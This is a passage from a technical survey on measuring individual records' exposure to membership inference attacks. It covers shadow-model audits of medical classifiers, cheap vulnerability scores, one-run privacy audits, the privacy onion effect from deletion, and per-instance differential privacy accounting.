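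Knolle and colleagues expected this, because the guarantee covers one record while their experiment adds or removes all of a patient's records. Under a Gaussian version of the guarantee, IN and OUT models are no easier to tell apart than two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means μ apart, so the AUC is at most Φ(μ/√2). With ε = 1 and δ = 1/21,799, roughly the values for PTB-XL, μ is about 0.3 and the limit is about 0.58. For a patient with four records, μ can be four times as large, which raises the limit to 0.80.

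Chance could produce the same result. With 200 models, the standard error for a harmless record is about 0.04, so about 2% of such records would score above 0.58. In PTB-XL, that would be several hundred patients, even if each had only one record. To separate the two explanations, an auditor could retest the patients above the limit on new models. Most of those with one record should fall below it, while some with many records might stay above.

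### An attack on two public models

The patient scores measure the risk from an attacker who can estimate each record's IN and OUT distributions, which takes many models. To test an attack that needs less computation, the researchers targeted two chest X-ray models from TorchXRayVision, a public library, one trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR. They used RMIA with a single reference model from the same library, trained on a third dataset, PadChest. The attacker didn't have to train any models or use a GPU.

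The researchers combined 25,000 images from CheXpert with 25,000 from MIMIC-CXR. For each target model, the images from its own dataset counted as members and the others as non-members. The pooled AUC was 0.61 against the CheXpert model and 0.65 against the MIMIC-CXR model.

These figures may partly reflect differences between the two hospitals' images. Knolle and colleagues acknowledge this but note that a real attacker would also face such differences. The experiment also gives no AUC for individual patients, so it doesn't show that an attacker with a single reference model could reach the near-perfect success found with 200 models.

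### How the design affects the findings

The accuracy of the Gaussian formula depends on the logits being normally distributed, and how well this holds varies between models. In *Exponential-Family Membership Inference*, tests rejected normality for about 6% of records with one CIFAR-10 network, close to the 5% expected by chance. With one CIFAR-100 network, they rejected it for 74% of the IN distributions. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) found that an attack based on normal distributions weakened only gradually as the distributions became less normal, but this doesn't show that the formula gives the right AUC for each record.

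Even so, the assumption can't make a safe record look almost perfectly exposed. If d is the difference between the true IN and OUT means and v is the sum of the true variances, Cantelli's inequality gives

$$\text{AUC} \ge \frac{d^2}{v+d^2}$$

for distributions of any shape. A Gaussian AUC of 0.95 requires d/√v to be 1.645, so the true AUC is at least 0.73, apart from sampling error in the means and variances. The Gaussian formula might therefore turn substantial exposure into near-perfect exposure, but not create it from nothing. Comparing the ranks of the saved scores would settle the matter without training more models.

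Taking the maximum over noisy estimates also raises patients' scores. If a patient has 20 records with true AUCs of 0.90 and independent errors, the highest estimate will be about 0.94 on average. This could push some EMBED patients' scores above 0.95, but it can't explain the skin or retinal results, where each patient's score comes from a single image.

Training on half of the patients probably overstates the risk from a model trained on all of them, though perhaps not by much for the most vulnerable patients. When Tobaben and colleagues fine-tuned models on tissue images, the attacker's advantage against the most vulnerable record fell by only about 17% with each doubling of the data. Most of the models in the medical audit were not fine-tuned, so the drop may be different for them.

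The limited pool of patients has a larger effect on estimates of average-dataset risk. Jälkö and colleagues' simple correction would lower an AUC of 0.95 to 0.88 and an AUC of 0.99 to 0.95. The share of skin images with an AUC above 0.95 could therefore be well below 1 in 10. However, the half-split estimate may be too low for the patients in one particular dataset.

These problems make the exact number of patients with an AUC above 0.95 uncertain, but they don't undermine the finding that pooled results can hide much higher individual risks. The limited pool and smaller training sets affect the pooled results too, and sampling error alone can't raise a record's AUC from 0.5 to 0.95. The limited pool also has fairly little effect on the subgroup results, because the simple correction lowers high AUCs without changing their order.

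Knolle and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The skin dataset has no patient identifiers, so they treated each image as a separate patient, which may understate the risk to anyone who contributed several images. Differences in breast density probably confound the comparison of racial groups in EMBED. The differentially private models might have diagnosed better if the researchers had tuned them separately for each value of ε. They also left out attackers who can see a model's parameters or interfere with its training, and they don't know whether the same groups would be most exposed to other kinds of attack. Their models only classify, but according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, Knolle plans to study generative medical models next.

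## Estimating vulnerability when many retrainings cost too much

Knolle and colleagues could train 200 models per dataset because their networks were small. If a model takes a week to train, 200 repetitions on the same hardware take almost four years. An auditor who can't retrain that many times can still look for signs of exposure in a single trained model, in the losses recorded during its training, or in the data alone. These methods can rank records, but they don't give a record's AUC or TPR, because those are frequencies over repeated trainings.

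### Scores from a single trained model

If leaving out a record would sharply raise the model's loss on it, the record is probably exposed. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé estimate this rise without retraining in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*. A record's gradient gives the direction and rate at which its loss changes as the parameters change. At the end of training, the gradients of all the records add up to roughly zero. Without the target record they would no longer cancel, so the parameters would move until they did. Dividing the target's gradient g by the curvature of the total loss estimates this move, and multiplying by g again turns it into a change in the target's loss. There are two versions of the formula, called the influence function (IF) and the Newton step (NS):

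$$\widehat{\Delta\ell}_{\text{IF}} = g^\top\Big(\sum_{j} H_j\Big)^{-1} g, \qquad \widehat{\Delta\ell}_{\text{NS}} = g^\top\Big(\sum_{j\neq i} H_j\Big)^{-1} g.$$

Here H_j is the matrix of second derivatives of record j's loss, and i is the target. The Newton step differs only in leaving the target out of the curvature.

In least-squares regression, the formulas need only the trained model's error e on the record and the record's leverage h:

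$$\widehat{\Delta\ell}_{\text{IF}} = 2he^2, \qquad \widehat{\Delta\ell}_{\text{NS}} = \frac{2he^2}{1-h}.$$

For the two records in the earlier regression example, whose labels were each 10 above the OUT prediction, they give:

| Record | Leverage | Squared error of IN model | True rise without the record | Influence function | Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | 0.04 | 92 | 7.8 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
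| x = 9.8 | 0.5 | 25 | 75 | 25 | 50 |

Both formulas give accurate estimates at low leverage and underestimates at high leverage, although the Newton step is closer. Ranking the records by the trained model's loss would put them in the wrong order. The record at x = 9.8 pulls the fitted line towards itself, which makes it vulnerable but also gives it the smaller error.

For a two-class classifier with confidence c in the correct label, the influence-function score is h(1 − c)/c, where h is a leverage that accounts for the model's confidence. The Newton step again divides this score by 1 − h.

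In a deep network, the full curvature matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, so Dorseuil and colleagues apply the formulas only to the last layer, which is a linear model whose inputs are the features the earlier layers produce. On CIFAR-10, this took about 30 seconds per model, compared with more than two hours for the full network. The full-network version also found fewer of the vulnerable images, possibly because the calculation converged only with heavy damping, which distorts the estimates.

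However, the earlier layers have already learned from the target record, and a last-layer formula can't remove its influence on them. Feldman and Zhang had the same problem when they retrained only the last layer, and almost all the memorisation they had measured disappeared. The score may still rank records well, but its size is a poor measure of their vulnerability.

### How well the scores find vulnerable records

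For each dataset, Dorseuil and colleagues trained 200 shadow models on random halves of the data and measured how often LiRA was right about each record. They then scored the records with each of 16 separate target models, took the top 5% from each, and checked how many of LiRA's most vulnerable 1% were among them. Choosing 5% of the records at random would find, on average, 5% of those most vulnerable records.

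| Data and model | Loss | Newton step | Loss, records not trained on | Newton step, records not trained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 54% | 63% | 75% | 79% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 24% | 37% | 43% | 48% |
| Blood cell images, linear classifier on a pretrained network | 74% | 90% | 86% | 96% |
| California house prices, neural network | 52% | 75% | 57% | 80% |
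| California house prices, ridge regression | 12% | 13% | 12% | 11% |
| Film reviews, BERT-tiny with all layers fine-tuned | 28% | 29% | not reported | not reported |
| Film reviews, linear classifier on BERT-base | 11% | 8% | not reported | not reported |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-50 | 22% | 18% | not reported | not reported |

Each CIFAR-10 target model was trained on 25,000 images. An auditor who kept the top 1,250 would have found about 157 of the 250 most vulnerable.

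The score did worse than plain loss on the linear BERT classifier (a linear probe). The researchers suspect this model learned very little, since its training loss hardly fell. On ImageNet-100, some models fitted almost all their training data, and the leverage carried nearly the same information as the loss. The researchers also had to approximate the curvature there because the last layer was so large.

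The ridge regression result is surprising, because the theory behind the score fits linear models best. A likely explanation is that this model has thousands of training records and few parameters, so no single record affects it much. Chance would then mostly determine which records are in LiRA's top 1%, and no score could predict them. The scores also found fewer of the records most vulnerable to RMIA than of those most vulnerable to LiRA, particularly in regression.

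Judging by the last two columns, an auditor could improve the estimates by training two models on complementary halves of the data and scoring each record with the model that didn't train on it. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, scoring unseen records raised the share found from 63% to 79%. Training two models on half the data each takes about as much compute as training one on all of it. The formula for unseen records is slightly different, because it estimates the effect of adding a record instead of removing one.

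Scoring all the records with one model was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than training the 200 shadow models. On CIFAR-10, training the shadow models took 13 GPU-hours.

### Losses recorded during training

Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, study how a record's loss changes during training. A typical record's loss falls early and stays low, but an unusual record's loss may stay high for many passes through the data (epochs), until the model memorises the record. The researchers save each record's loss after every epoch, then compute the interquartile range of that record's losses, which is the 75th percentile minus the 25th.

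Suppose training lasts 100 epochs. If a record's loss stays near 2 for 70 epochs and then drops to almost zero, its interquartile range is about 2. If the loss drops after 10 epochs, the range is close to zero. The range is also close to zero if the loss drops after 80 epochs, because the 25th and 75th percentiles are then both near 2. The score can therefore miss a record that the model memorises late. The mean loss over all epochs doesn't have this problem, and it worked about as well in the experiments.

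The main test used a CIFAR-10 model with 25,000 training images. LiRA, with 256 shadow models, detected 2,435 of them at an FPR of 0.1%. Of the 250 images with the highest interquartile range, 92% were among those 2,435. When the researchers ranked images by final loss instead, only 21% of the top 250 were. The top 5% by interquartile range contained 39% of the detected images, and the top 20% contained about 90%.

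The 92% can't be compared directly with the 63% that the Newton-step score achieved on CIFAR-10, because the two tests had different targets. Pollock and colleagues counted an image as vulnerable if LiRA detected it in one particular model, and nearly 10% of the images qualified. Dorseuil and colleagues looked for the 1% of records that LiRA classified correctly most often across many models. The loss histories came from the same training run as LiRA's detections, so they may partly reflect random effects specific to that run. That would help someone who cares only about the released model but mislead someone assessing the training procedure.

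In the tests, RMIA with only two shadow models identified vulnerable images slightly more accurately than the method did, although the abstract reports that the method outperforms attacks that use few shadow models. The researchers counted an image as vulnerable if any of three attacks detected it. By that standard, 93% of the top 250 images by interquartile range were vulnerable, compared with 96% for RMIA. The comparison favours RMIA somewhat, because a version with 256 shadow models was one of the three attacks. Even so, RMIA is a good alternative for an auditor who can train two extra models.

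Saving the losses added about 1% to the time per epoch, or roughly 20% when the model trained on altered images and needed a separate pass over the originals. But the developer has to set this up before training begins. The method suits models trained on each record many times. If a language model trains on each text only once, an auditor would have to save copies of the model during training and query them all. Pollock and colleagues also found no principled way to choose a cut-off for the score, so it ranks records but doesn't show how many are vulnerable.

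### Distances between records

For synthetic data, an auditor can rank people before training any generator. Meeus, Guépin and colleagues (2023), in *Achilles' Heels*, score each record by its average distance to its five nearest neighbours:

$$V_5(x) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} d(x, x_{(j)}).$$

The distance d between two records is one minus their similarity, averaged over their categorical and continuous attributes. It is zero for identical records.

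The researchers chose ten records with this score and ten with each of three other methods, then attacked them all. Each attack used 4,000 shadow datasets and 200 test datasets and took 1.5 to 6 hours, so attacking every record in a dataset of 1,000 could take 250 days. The mean AUCs were:

| How the ten records were chosen | UK census, Synthpop | UK census, Baynet | Adult, Synthpop | Adult, Baynet |
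|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| One rare or extreme value | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Lowest likelihood if attributes were independent | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Largest distance to neighbours | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Changing the number of neighbours from five to anything between one and 50 made little difference on the Adult data with Synthpop.

A test on ten records can show that the score picks exposed people, but not how many it misses. *The DCR Delusion* (2025) gives some evidence on this from an attack on all 1,000 records in an Adult dataset, with Baynet as the generator. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 records and at least 0.8 for 54. The paper's main experiments attacked only the 100 records with the largest distances, which could include at most half of the 200. The paper reports that this selection missed a significant share of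 the vulnerable records.

The distance score also does not depend on how the generator works, so it ranks records the same way for a generator that copies its training data and for one with strong differential privacy. Meeus and colleagues found that their attacks failed against a differentially private generator at ε = 1, whichever records they chose. For a classifier, a distance between inputs would also fail to flag a mislabelled photograph as vulnerable if it looks like many others.

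Pathak, Basak and Jana (2026), in *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators*, use a different distance, from each real record to the nearest synthetic one. They estimate how often each distance occurs among training records and among records kept out of training. If these densities are f_in and f_out, the estimated probability that a record at distance d is a member is

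$$P(\text{member}\mid d) = \frac{f_{\text{in}}(d)}{f_{\text{in}}(d)+f_{\text{out}}(d)},$$

assuming that membership was as likely as not beforehand. This needs no shadow models, and the researchers report that it is on average about 200,000 times faster than attacks that use them. Its accuracy was 97.5% for one generator trained on the Texas-100X data, but about 50%, the same as guessing, for four of the six generators trained on UK census data.

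The probability the formula gives for a record doesn't measure the person's vulnerability. Someone with very common attributes will have a close synthetic match whether or not the generator trained on their record. A result near 50% also doesn't prove that the person is safe. In *The DCR Delusion*, all the synthetic datasets in the 1,000-record experiment passed standard distance-based privacy tests, even though the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.8 for 54 people.

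### Estimating the risk for a whole model

In *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, Dodd and colleagues estimate how many members LiRA would detect, without trying to identify which ones. For image classifiers, they measure the share of non-members whose losses are higher than almost every member's. When this share is large, the model has probably memorised some members that would otherwise have had similarly high losses.

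Across ten types of image model and four datasets, this share predicted LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points. That error is fairly large, since LiRA's TPR on the models Pollock and colleagues tested ranged from about 5% to 24%. For GPT-2 language models, the AUC of a simple loss attack was a better predictor, with a typical error of 1.8 points.

A developer comparing 20 training recipes could use this method to discard the leakiest ones. It can't show that a recipe is safe for any particular individual, because it estimates only a pooled TPR.

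### Auditing with one training run

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* produces a valid lower bound on ε from a single model. The auditor prepares many canaries and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it. After training a model on the included canaries and the ordinary data, the auditor scores every canary, guesses "in" for those with the highest scores and "out" for those with the lowest, and may make no guess for the rest.

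With δ = 0, the usual accuracy limit of e^ε/(1 + e^ε) applies to each guess. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski proved that the auditor can calculate a valid bound as if the guesses were independent, even though they all come from one model. Suppose 90 of 100 guesses are right. If ε were 1.6, a score at least that high would occur at most about 5% of the time, so the auditor can report a lower bound on ε of about 1.6 with 95% confidence. In a CIFAR-10 test where the auditor could see the parameters throughout training, the method gave a lower bound of 1.8, compared with a theoretical upper bound of 4.

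The evidence comes from many canaries, each included in or left out of training by a single coin toss. If Alice's record were among them, the auditor would make at most one guess about her, so the result describes the training algorithm and not her record. Jälkö and colleagues add that real records may be more or less vulnerable than the canaries.

Even as a test of the algorithm, one run has limits that more canaries can't remove. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, prove this with three simple algorithms, none of which satisfies DP for any finite ε:

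- An algorithm publishes one training record, chosen at random. An auditor who has to guess about many records is right only about half the time, because the output reveals nothing about most of them.
- An algorithm publishes the whole dataset with a small probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. A single run will probably show nothing, and the auditor's expected accuracy is only 1/2 + p/2.
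- An algorithm takes a list of zeros and ones and publishes whether the number of ones is odd or even. Anyone who knows all the other entries can work out the last one, but an auditor who doesn't know them learns nothing about any single entry.

The researchers call the last problem interference and find it to be the main obstacle when auditing the standard algorithm for training neural networks with DP. Variation in the other records can similarly hide a target's effect in a half-split experiment. A leave-one-out audit can get arbitrarily close to the true ε for any algorithm, given well-chosen datasets and enough repeated runs.

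Some of the looseness comes from the statistics. Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, note that the one-run bound is too low even for a procedure that only adds Gaussian noise to a number. They get tighter bounds by modelling the whole trade-off between false positives and missed members instead of using a single pair of ε and δ. This improves the test of the algorithm but adds no evidence about Alice.

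### Large language models

Hayes and colleagues tested whether the shadow-model approach still works for language models. They trained GPT-2 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on more than 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from C4, a large collection of web text. They used up to 256 shadow models for their attacks, and LiRA was still improving at 256. LiRA worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

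Dodd and colleagues suggest why language models are harder to attack than image classifiers. Training an image classifier on an unusual picture makes its output for that picture vary much less between training runs, and LiRA can use this change in spread as well as the change in the mean. In GPT-2 models the spread hardly changes, so LiRA has only a small shift in the mean to use. The researchers suggest that this happens when the training data contains many near-copies, because similar texts already determine most of what the model learns from any one text.

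An AUC below 0.7 over many texts doesn't rule out high exposure for some of them. Testing one model can't identify those texts, because retraining can reverse the attack's classification of many texts. The weaker attacks that researchers have used on large language models don't require shadow models, but Hayes and colleagues describe the success of these attacks as close to arbitrary. They also found that the link between attack success and related privacy measures was less straightforward than earlier work had suggested. A score that takes little compute and works on image classifiers therefore needs to be tested separately on language models.

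### Counterfactual memorisation

A language model can often complete a famous quotation even if a particular page containing it was never in its training data. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, wanted a measure that ignores such common knowledge. They train models on random subsets of a dataset and compare those that saw a text with those that didn't. As *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the definition, a text x in dataset D has the score

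$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S\subset D,\,x\in S}\big[L(A(S),x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S'\subset D,\,x\notin S'}\big[L(A(S'),x)\big],$$

where A is the training algorithm and L measures how accurately the model predicts the text. Suppose that IN models predict 98% of the words in a standard software licence correctly and OUT models predict 97%. The licence scores only 0.01, even though every model can recite it. If the figures for a discharge note are 80% and 35%, the note scores 0.45.

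This is close to Feldman and Zhang's estimate of memorisation, but it uses a measure suited to text. It also resembles leave-one-out, except that the other training texts change from model to model, so it measures memorisation averaged over many possible training sets.

Zhang and colleagues found memorisation in all three text collections they studied. Their experiments used 400 models, according to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024). The most memorised texts tended to be unconventional, such as text in capitals, tables, bullet lists and multilingual passages. The researchers acknowledge that their models and datasets were far smaller than those of modern systems.

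As with Feldman and Zhang's score, a text with a small difference can still be highly exposed, so an auditor who has trained the models should also calculate an AUC for each text.

### Fine-tuned models

Retraining takes much less computing when a developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on a smaller private dataset. In the 2026 experiments by Dorseuil and colleagues, fine-tuning a very small BERT model on film reviews took six minutes on one GPU, so 200 such models took 20 GPU-hours. The Newton-step score identified only 29% of the most vulnerable 1% of these reviews, so an auditor who relied on it would have missed most of that group to save less than a day of computing.

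Larger models take longer, but a full experiment may still be possible. If one fine-tuning run takes three hours on a GPU, 200 runs take 25 days on one GPU or about three days on eight.

Such an experiment measures only the exposure that comes from fine-tuning. All the models start from the same pretrained network, so comparing them can't show whose records were in the pretraining data. If a patient's note was in both the pretraining and fine-tuning data, even the OUT models have learned from it, and the experiment may make the note look safer than it is.

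### Screening first, then retraining

A score that takes little compute is most useful for deciding which records to test properly. Pollock and colleagues suggest future research on combining their method with selective training of shadow models. The auditor should also test a random sample of the unflagged records to find out what the score misses.

Screening saves no training in an ordinary half-split experiment, where the same 200 models can cover 500 records or 50,000. It helps when the amount of training grows with the number of records, as it does with leave-one-out experiments and the attacks on synthetic data. It also allows a compromise between the half-split and leave-one-out designs, in which the auditor tosses a coin to include or exclude each selected record and keeps all the others in every training set. The one-run audit assigns its canaries in the same way, but this design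 uses real records and many training runs.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients with one record each:

1. The auditor scores all 10,000 records and flags the top 500.
2. The auditor draws another 500 at random from the remaining 9,500.
3. For each of 200 models, the auditor tosses a coin for each of these 1,000 records and includes about half of them, together with all 9,000 unselected records.
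4. The auditor compares the IN and OUT models for each of the 1,000 records.

A leave-one-out experiment on the same 1,000 records, with 100 shared IN models and 100 OUT models for each record, would need 100,100 models. The compromise needs 200, each trained on about 95% of the data. Because 9,000 records are in every training set, the results should be much closer to fixed-dataset risk than those of an ordinary half-split experiment. They can still differ from that risk if two selected records are near-copies of each other, so the auditor can run a small leave-one-out experiment for any such pair.

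The random sample can be used to estimate how many vulnerable records the screen missed. Suppose 120 of the flagged records and four of the 500 sampled records have an AUC above 0.8. Four in 500 is 0.8%, so about 76 of the 9,500 unflagged records would be above that threshold. The screen would then have found 120 of about 196 such records, or 61%. This estimate is rough, because four in 500 is consistent with about 20 to 190 missed records.

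The screen may have missed some vulnerable records even if the sample contains none. With a sample of 500, up to about 57 of the 9,500 records could still have an AUC above 0.8, at 95% confidence. With a sample of 100, the limit would be about 280. These limits assume that the AUCs are accurate. With 200 models, an AUC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.03, so records close to the cut-off may be misclassified.

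The auditor can use the sample better by drawing more of it from records just below the cut-off. In the CIFAR-10 test of loss histories, the top 5% contained 39% of the vulnerable images and the top 20% about 90%, so roughly half of them lay in between. An auditor might test 300 records from that band and 200 from the records below it. To estimate the total missed, the auditor multiplies the vulnerable share in each group by the group's size and adds the results.

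Even a small sample of the records a screen did not select can show that the screen misses vulnerable ones. In the Adult experiment in *The DCR Delusion*, at least 100 of the 900 records outside the top 100 had an AUC of 0.6 or more. A random sample of 50 from those 900 would have included at least five of these vulnerable records on average.

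## Deciding what to do about vulnerable records

Suppose an auditor retests Alice's record on 200 new models and gets an AUC of 0.95. The auditor can say that the tested attack separates models trained on her record from models trained without it, provided the attacker has everything the experiment assumed, which might be her complete record, the model's confidence score, and shadow models that follow the target's training recipe. The AUC isn't the probability that someone will expose her, since an attacker who knows only her age and postcode, for example, can't run this attack.

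An AUC of 0.52 for Carla's record shows only that this attack did little better than guessing. A stronger attack might detect that her record was used in training, and her exposure may change if the training data changes. A low score therefore doesn't justify telling her that she is safe, although a high score can justify protecting her.

### Deleting the exposed records

The obvious remedy is to delete the most exposed records and train again. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 training images. They trained 200,000 models on random halves of the data, at 16 GPU-seconds per model, and used LiRA to measure how often the attack was right about each image. They then deleted the 5,000 most exposed images and repeated the experiment with the other 45,000. On CIFAR-10, these were the TPRs at an FPR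 of 0.01%:

| Images attacked | Data the models drew on | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | All 50,000 | 1.5% |
| The 45,000 least exposed | All 50,000 | 0.1% |
| The same 45,000 | Those 45,000 only | 0.6% |

If deletion had not affected the remaining images, the TPR would have fallen to 0.1%, a 15-fold improvement. It fell only to 0.6% because some of those images became easier to attack. The researchers call this the privacy onion effect, since removing one layer of vulnerable records exposes another.

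The experiments ruled out several simpler explanations for the effect. Two separate sets of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images, so measurement noise was negligible. Deleting 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 least exposed, left the attack about as successful as before, so the smaller dataset wasn't the cause. The remaining CIFAR-10 images stayed just as exposed when 5,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-100 images replaced the deleted ones, so the cause wasn't that deletion freed up room in the network to memorise other images. The effect also persisted after 5,275 duplicates were removed, and deleting the images in 50 rounds of 100 rather than all at once made almost no difference.

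### Why deleting one record exposes another

Deletion has this effect because a record's exposure depends on the other records in the data. In the earlier regression example, suppose Alice and Bob both have x = 9.8 and the same label, 10 above the line fitted to everyone else's records. A model trained on Bob's record but not Alice's predicts 34.4 for her, and adding her record raises this only to 36.1. With a noise standard deviation of 2, her AUC is 0.72. If Bob's record is deleted, adding Alice's raises the prediction from 29.4 to 34.4, and her AUC increases to 0.96.

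In neural networks, records can reduce each other's exposure without being near-copies. Carlini and colleagues picked ten images, none with duplicates, whose exposure had risen most after the deletion. The attacker's average advantage against them had risen from 0.42 to 0.80. Deleting only the 25 images that most influenced each one's exposure raised the advantage by 0.22, more than half of the full increase. The same procedure raised it by 0.08 for ten random images. For ten images that had looked safe, the advantage rose from about 0.02 to 0.14 on average.

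Someone who withdraws consent can therefore expose another person, and the most exposed people may be the most likely to withdraw. An attacker could even have particular records deleted to expose a target. Duplicating an exposed record doesn't help either. If both copies enter and leave the data together, the attacker has to tell zero copies from two, which is easier than telling zero from one.

Deleting a person's record protects them in any model trained afterwards, so none of this is a reason to refuse deletion requests. But deletion is a poor general defence, and it removes unusual cases that a model may need. In the medical audit, deleting the most vulnerable 1% of mammograms would have removed about 13% of those with a finding suspicious of cancer.

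After any deletion, addition or correction, the auditor has to measure the remaining records again. A half-split table allows a first check without new training. If Bob's record is deleted, about 500 of 1,000 models were trained without it, and the auditor can recalculate Alice's AUC from those alone. This works for one or two deletions, but only about 31 of the 1,000 models would leave out five particular records, so larger changes require training new models.

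*Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* rejects deleting exposed records because of the onion effect. It suggests instead that auditors use them as canaries or that developers give them extra protection during private training. Developers can also reduce everyone's exposure by changing the training recipe, as in the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison, but this doesn't guarantee protection against other attacks.

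### Upper bounds for one record

DP does give a guarantee, but its ε has to cover every possible record in every possible dataset. Wang (2017), in *Per-instance Differential Privacy*, defines a version for one record z and one fixed set Z of other records. A training procedure A satisfies it if, for every set S of possible results,

$$\Pr[A(Z)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(Z\cup\{z\})\in S]+\delta$$

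and the same holds with the two datasets exchanged. This is the formal counterpart of fixed-dataset risk. Taking the largest ε over all datasets and records gives standard DP.

In the regression example, with a noise standard deviation of 2 and δ = 0.00001, releasing one noisy prediction for the target record has a per-instance ε of about 0.7 when that record is at x = 2 and about 13 when it is at x = 9.8. Standard DP would give no finite ε here because nothing limits how extreme a record could be.

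A per-instance ε gives an upper bound on an attack's success, because the proof covers every attack, including one by someone who knows all the other records. If ε is 0.7, no attack on that prediction can have a TPR above about 2% at an FPR of 1%. The attack in the earlier table reached 1.7%. An audit gives a lower bound, which is close to the upper bound in this example but can be far below it for a neural network.

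Calculating a per-instance ε for a neural network is hard because the distribution of trained models has no formula. Researchers instead add up the privacy loss over the steps of noisy training. At each step, the standard algorithm, DP-SGD, calculates a gradient for each record in the batch (how that record would change the model), shrinks any gradient longer than a limit C, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the gradients. Standard accounting calculates every record's privacy loss as if its gradient had length C at each step.

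Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, charge each record for its actual gradient. They measure the loss with the Rényi divergence, which describes how far apart two distributions P and Q are:

$$D_\alpha(P\|Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\int\left(\frac{dP}{dQ}\right)^{\alpha}dQ.$$

A record has an individual loss of ρ if this divergence, between results with and without the record, is at most ρ in both directions for every dataset that contains it. If all records take part in a step, a gradient g costs its record

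$$\rho=\frac{\alpha\|g\|^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A record whose gradients are a fifth as long as another's therefore uses up its privacy budget 25 times more slowly. Feldman and Zrnic proved that training can drop each record just before its total exceeds the budget and still give everyone the formal guarantee. The difficulty was that each step's cost depends on the results of earlier steps, whereas standard accounting fixes the costs in advance.

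Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, leave the training unchanged and report an ε for each record, given the models that this particular run passed through. These guarantees hold different things fixed:

| Guarantee | Target record | Other records | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DP | Any | Any | Any |
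| Individual Rényi DP | Fixed | Any | Any |
| Per-instance DP | Fixed | Fixed | Any |
| Output-specific DP (Yu and colleagues' version) | Fixed | Any | Fixed up to the last step |

Yu and colleagues found individual ε values from 1.0 to 7.8 for a CIFAR-10 model with an overall ε of 7.8. About 35% of the images had the maximum value, compared with about 3% for a model trained on MNIST. Images with a higher final loss tended to have a higher ε. The average ε was 44% higher for cats, the class the model recognised worst, than for cars, the class it recognised best.

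To save time, the researchers measured the gradients only a few times per pass through the data and reused the results, so the reported values are close estimates rather than strict upper bounds. A variant that clips each gradient to its last measured length gives exact values. Neither kind of accounting gives an upper bound for a network trained without added noise, so attacks are usually the only evidence about such a model.

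### Why the individual values are sensitive

A low ε can itself reveal something about a person. In a noisy survey of average income, for example, people with incomes near the average have a low individual loss, so anyone who learns Alice's loss learns roughly how far her income is from it. For this reason, Feldman and Zrnic stress that an individual bound alone isn't a formal guarantee.

A person's own ε can also reveal other people's data. Redberg and Wang (2021), in *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy*, give an example in which a data holder counts the people with some condition, adds Gaussian noise and publishes the result. If the true count is Q and the published figure is o, the privacy loss for someone who would add one to the count is

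$$\varepsilon=\frac{|2o-2Q-1|}{2\sigma^2}.$$

A person's ε is the size of the log likelihood ratio for the published figure with and without her. Suppose the true count Q is 100, the noise has a standard deviation of 10 and the published figure is 107.3. An attacker who knows she isn't in the data and learns that her ε is 0.068 can solve for Q. The solutions are 100 and 113.6, and Q must be a whole number, so the attacker learns the exact count despite the noise.

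Wang advises data holders to keep per-instance values confidential, even from the people who contributed the data, because each value depends on everyone else's records. Yu and colleagues, however, prove that data holders can safely tell each person their own output-specific ε, because it depends only on that person's record and on models that the training procedure already protects. They also published the average and several quantiles of these values using an extra ε of 0.1, with an average error of 0.9% on CIFAR-10. Redberg and Wang developed a function that anyone can apply to their own data to get a bound on their privacy loss.

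No such proof covers the AUCs from an ordinary audit. A list of names and scores would show who was in the data, and even one person's score can reveal information about others. If Alice has a rare condition but her AUC is close to 0.5, she might guess that a relative with the same condition also took part.

### Are the attacks realistic?

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that these attacks pose little threat in practice. In their view, treating them as the main measure of privacy leads developers to sacrifice accuracy for unnecessary protection. They set five conditions for a genuine threat:

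- The training data allows a sensitive disclosure. It covers a whole population, no two records match what the attacker knows but differ in the confidential attribute, and the attacker's knowledge is plausible.
- The model isn't overfitted, with accuracy on training data at most 10 percentage points higher than on test data.
- The model is competitive, with test accuracy within 5% of the best published result.
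- The attack finds some members with an FPR near zero, and at least 95% of its "member" verdicts are correct when 10% of candidates are members.
- The attack is affordable. Training two or more extra models counts as a high cost.

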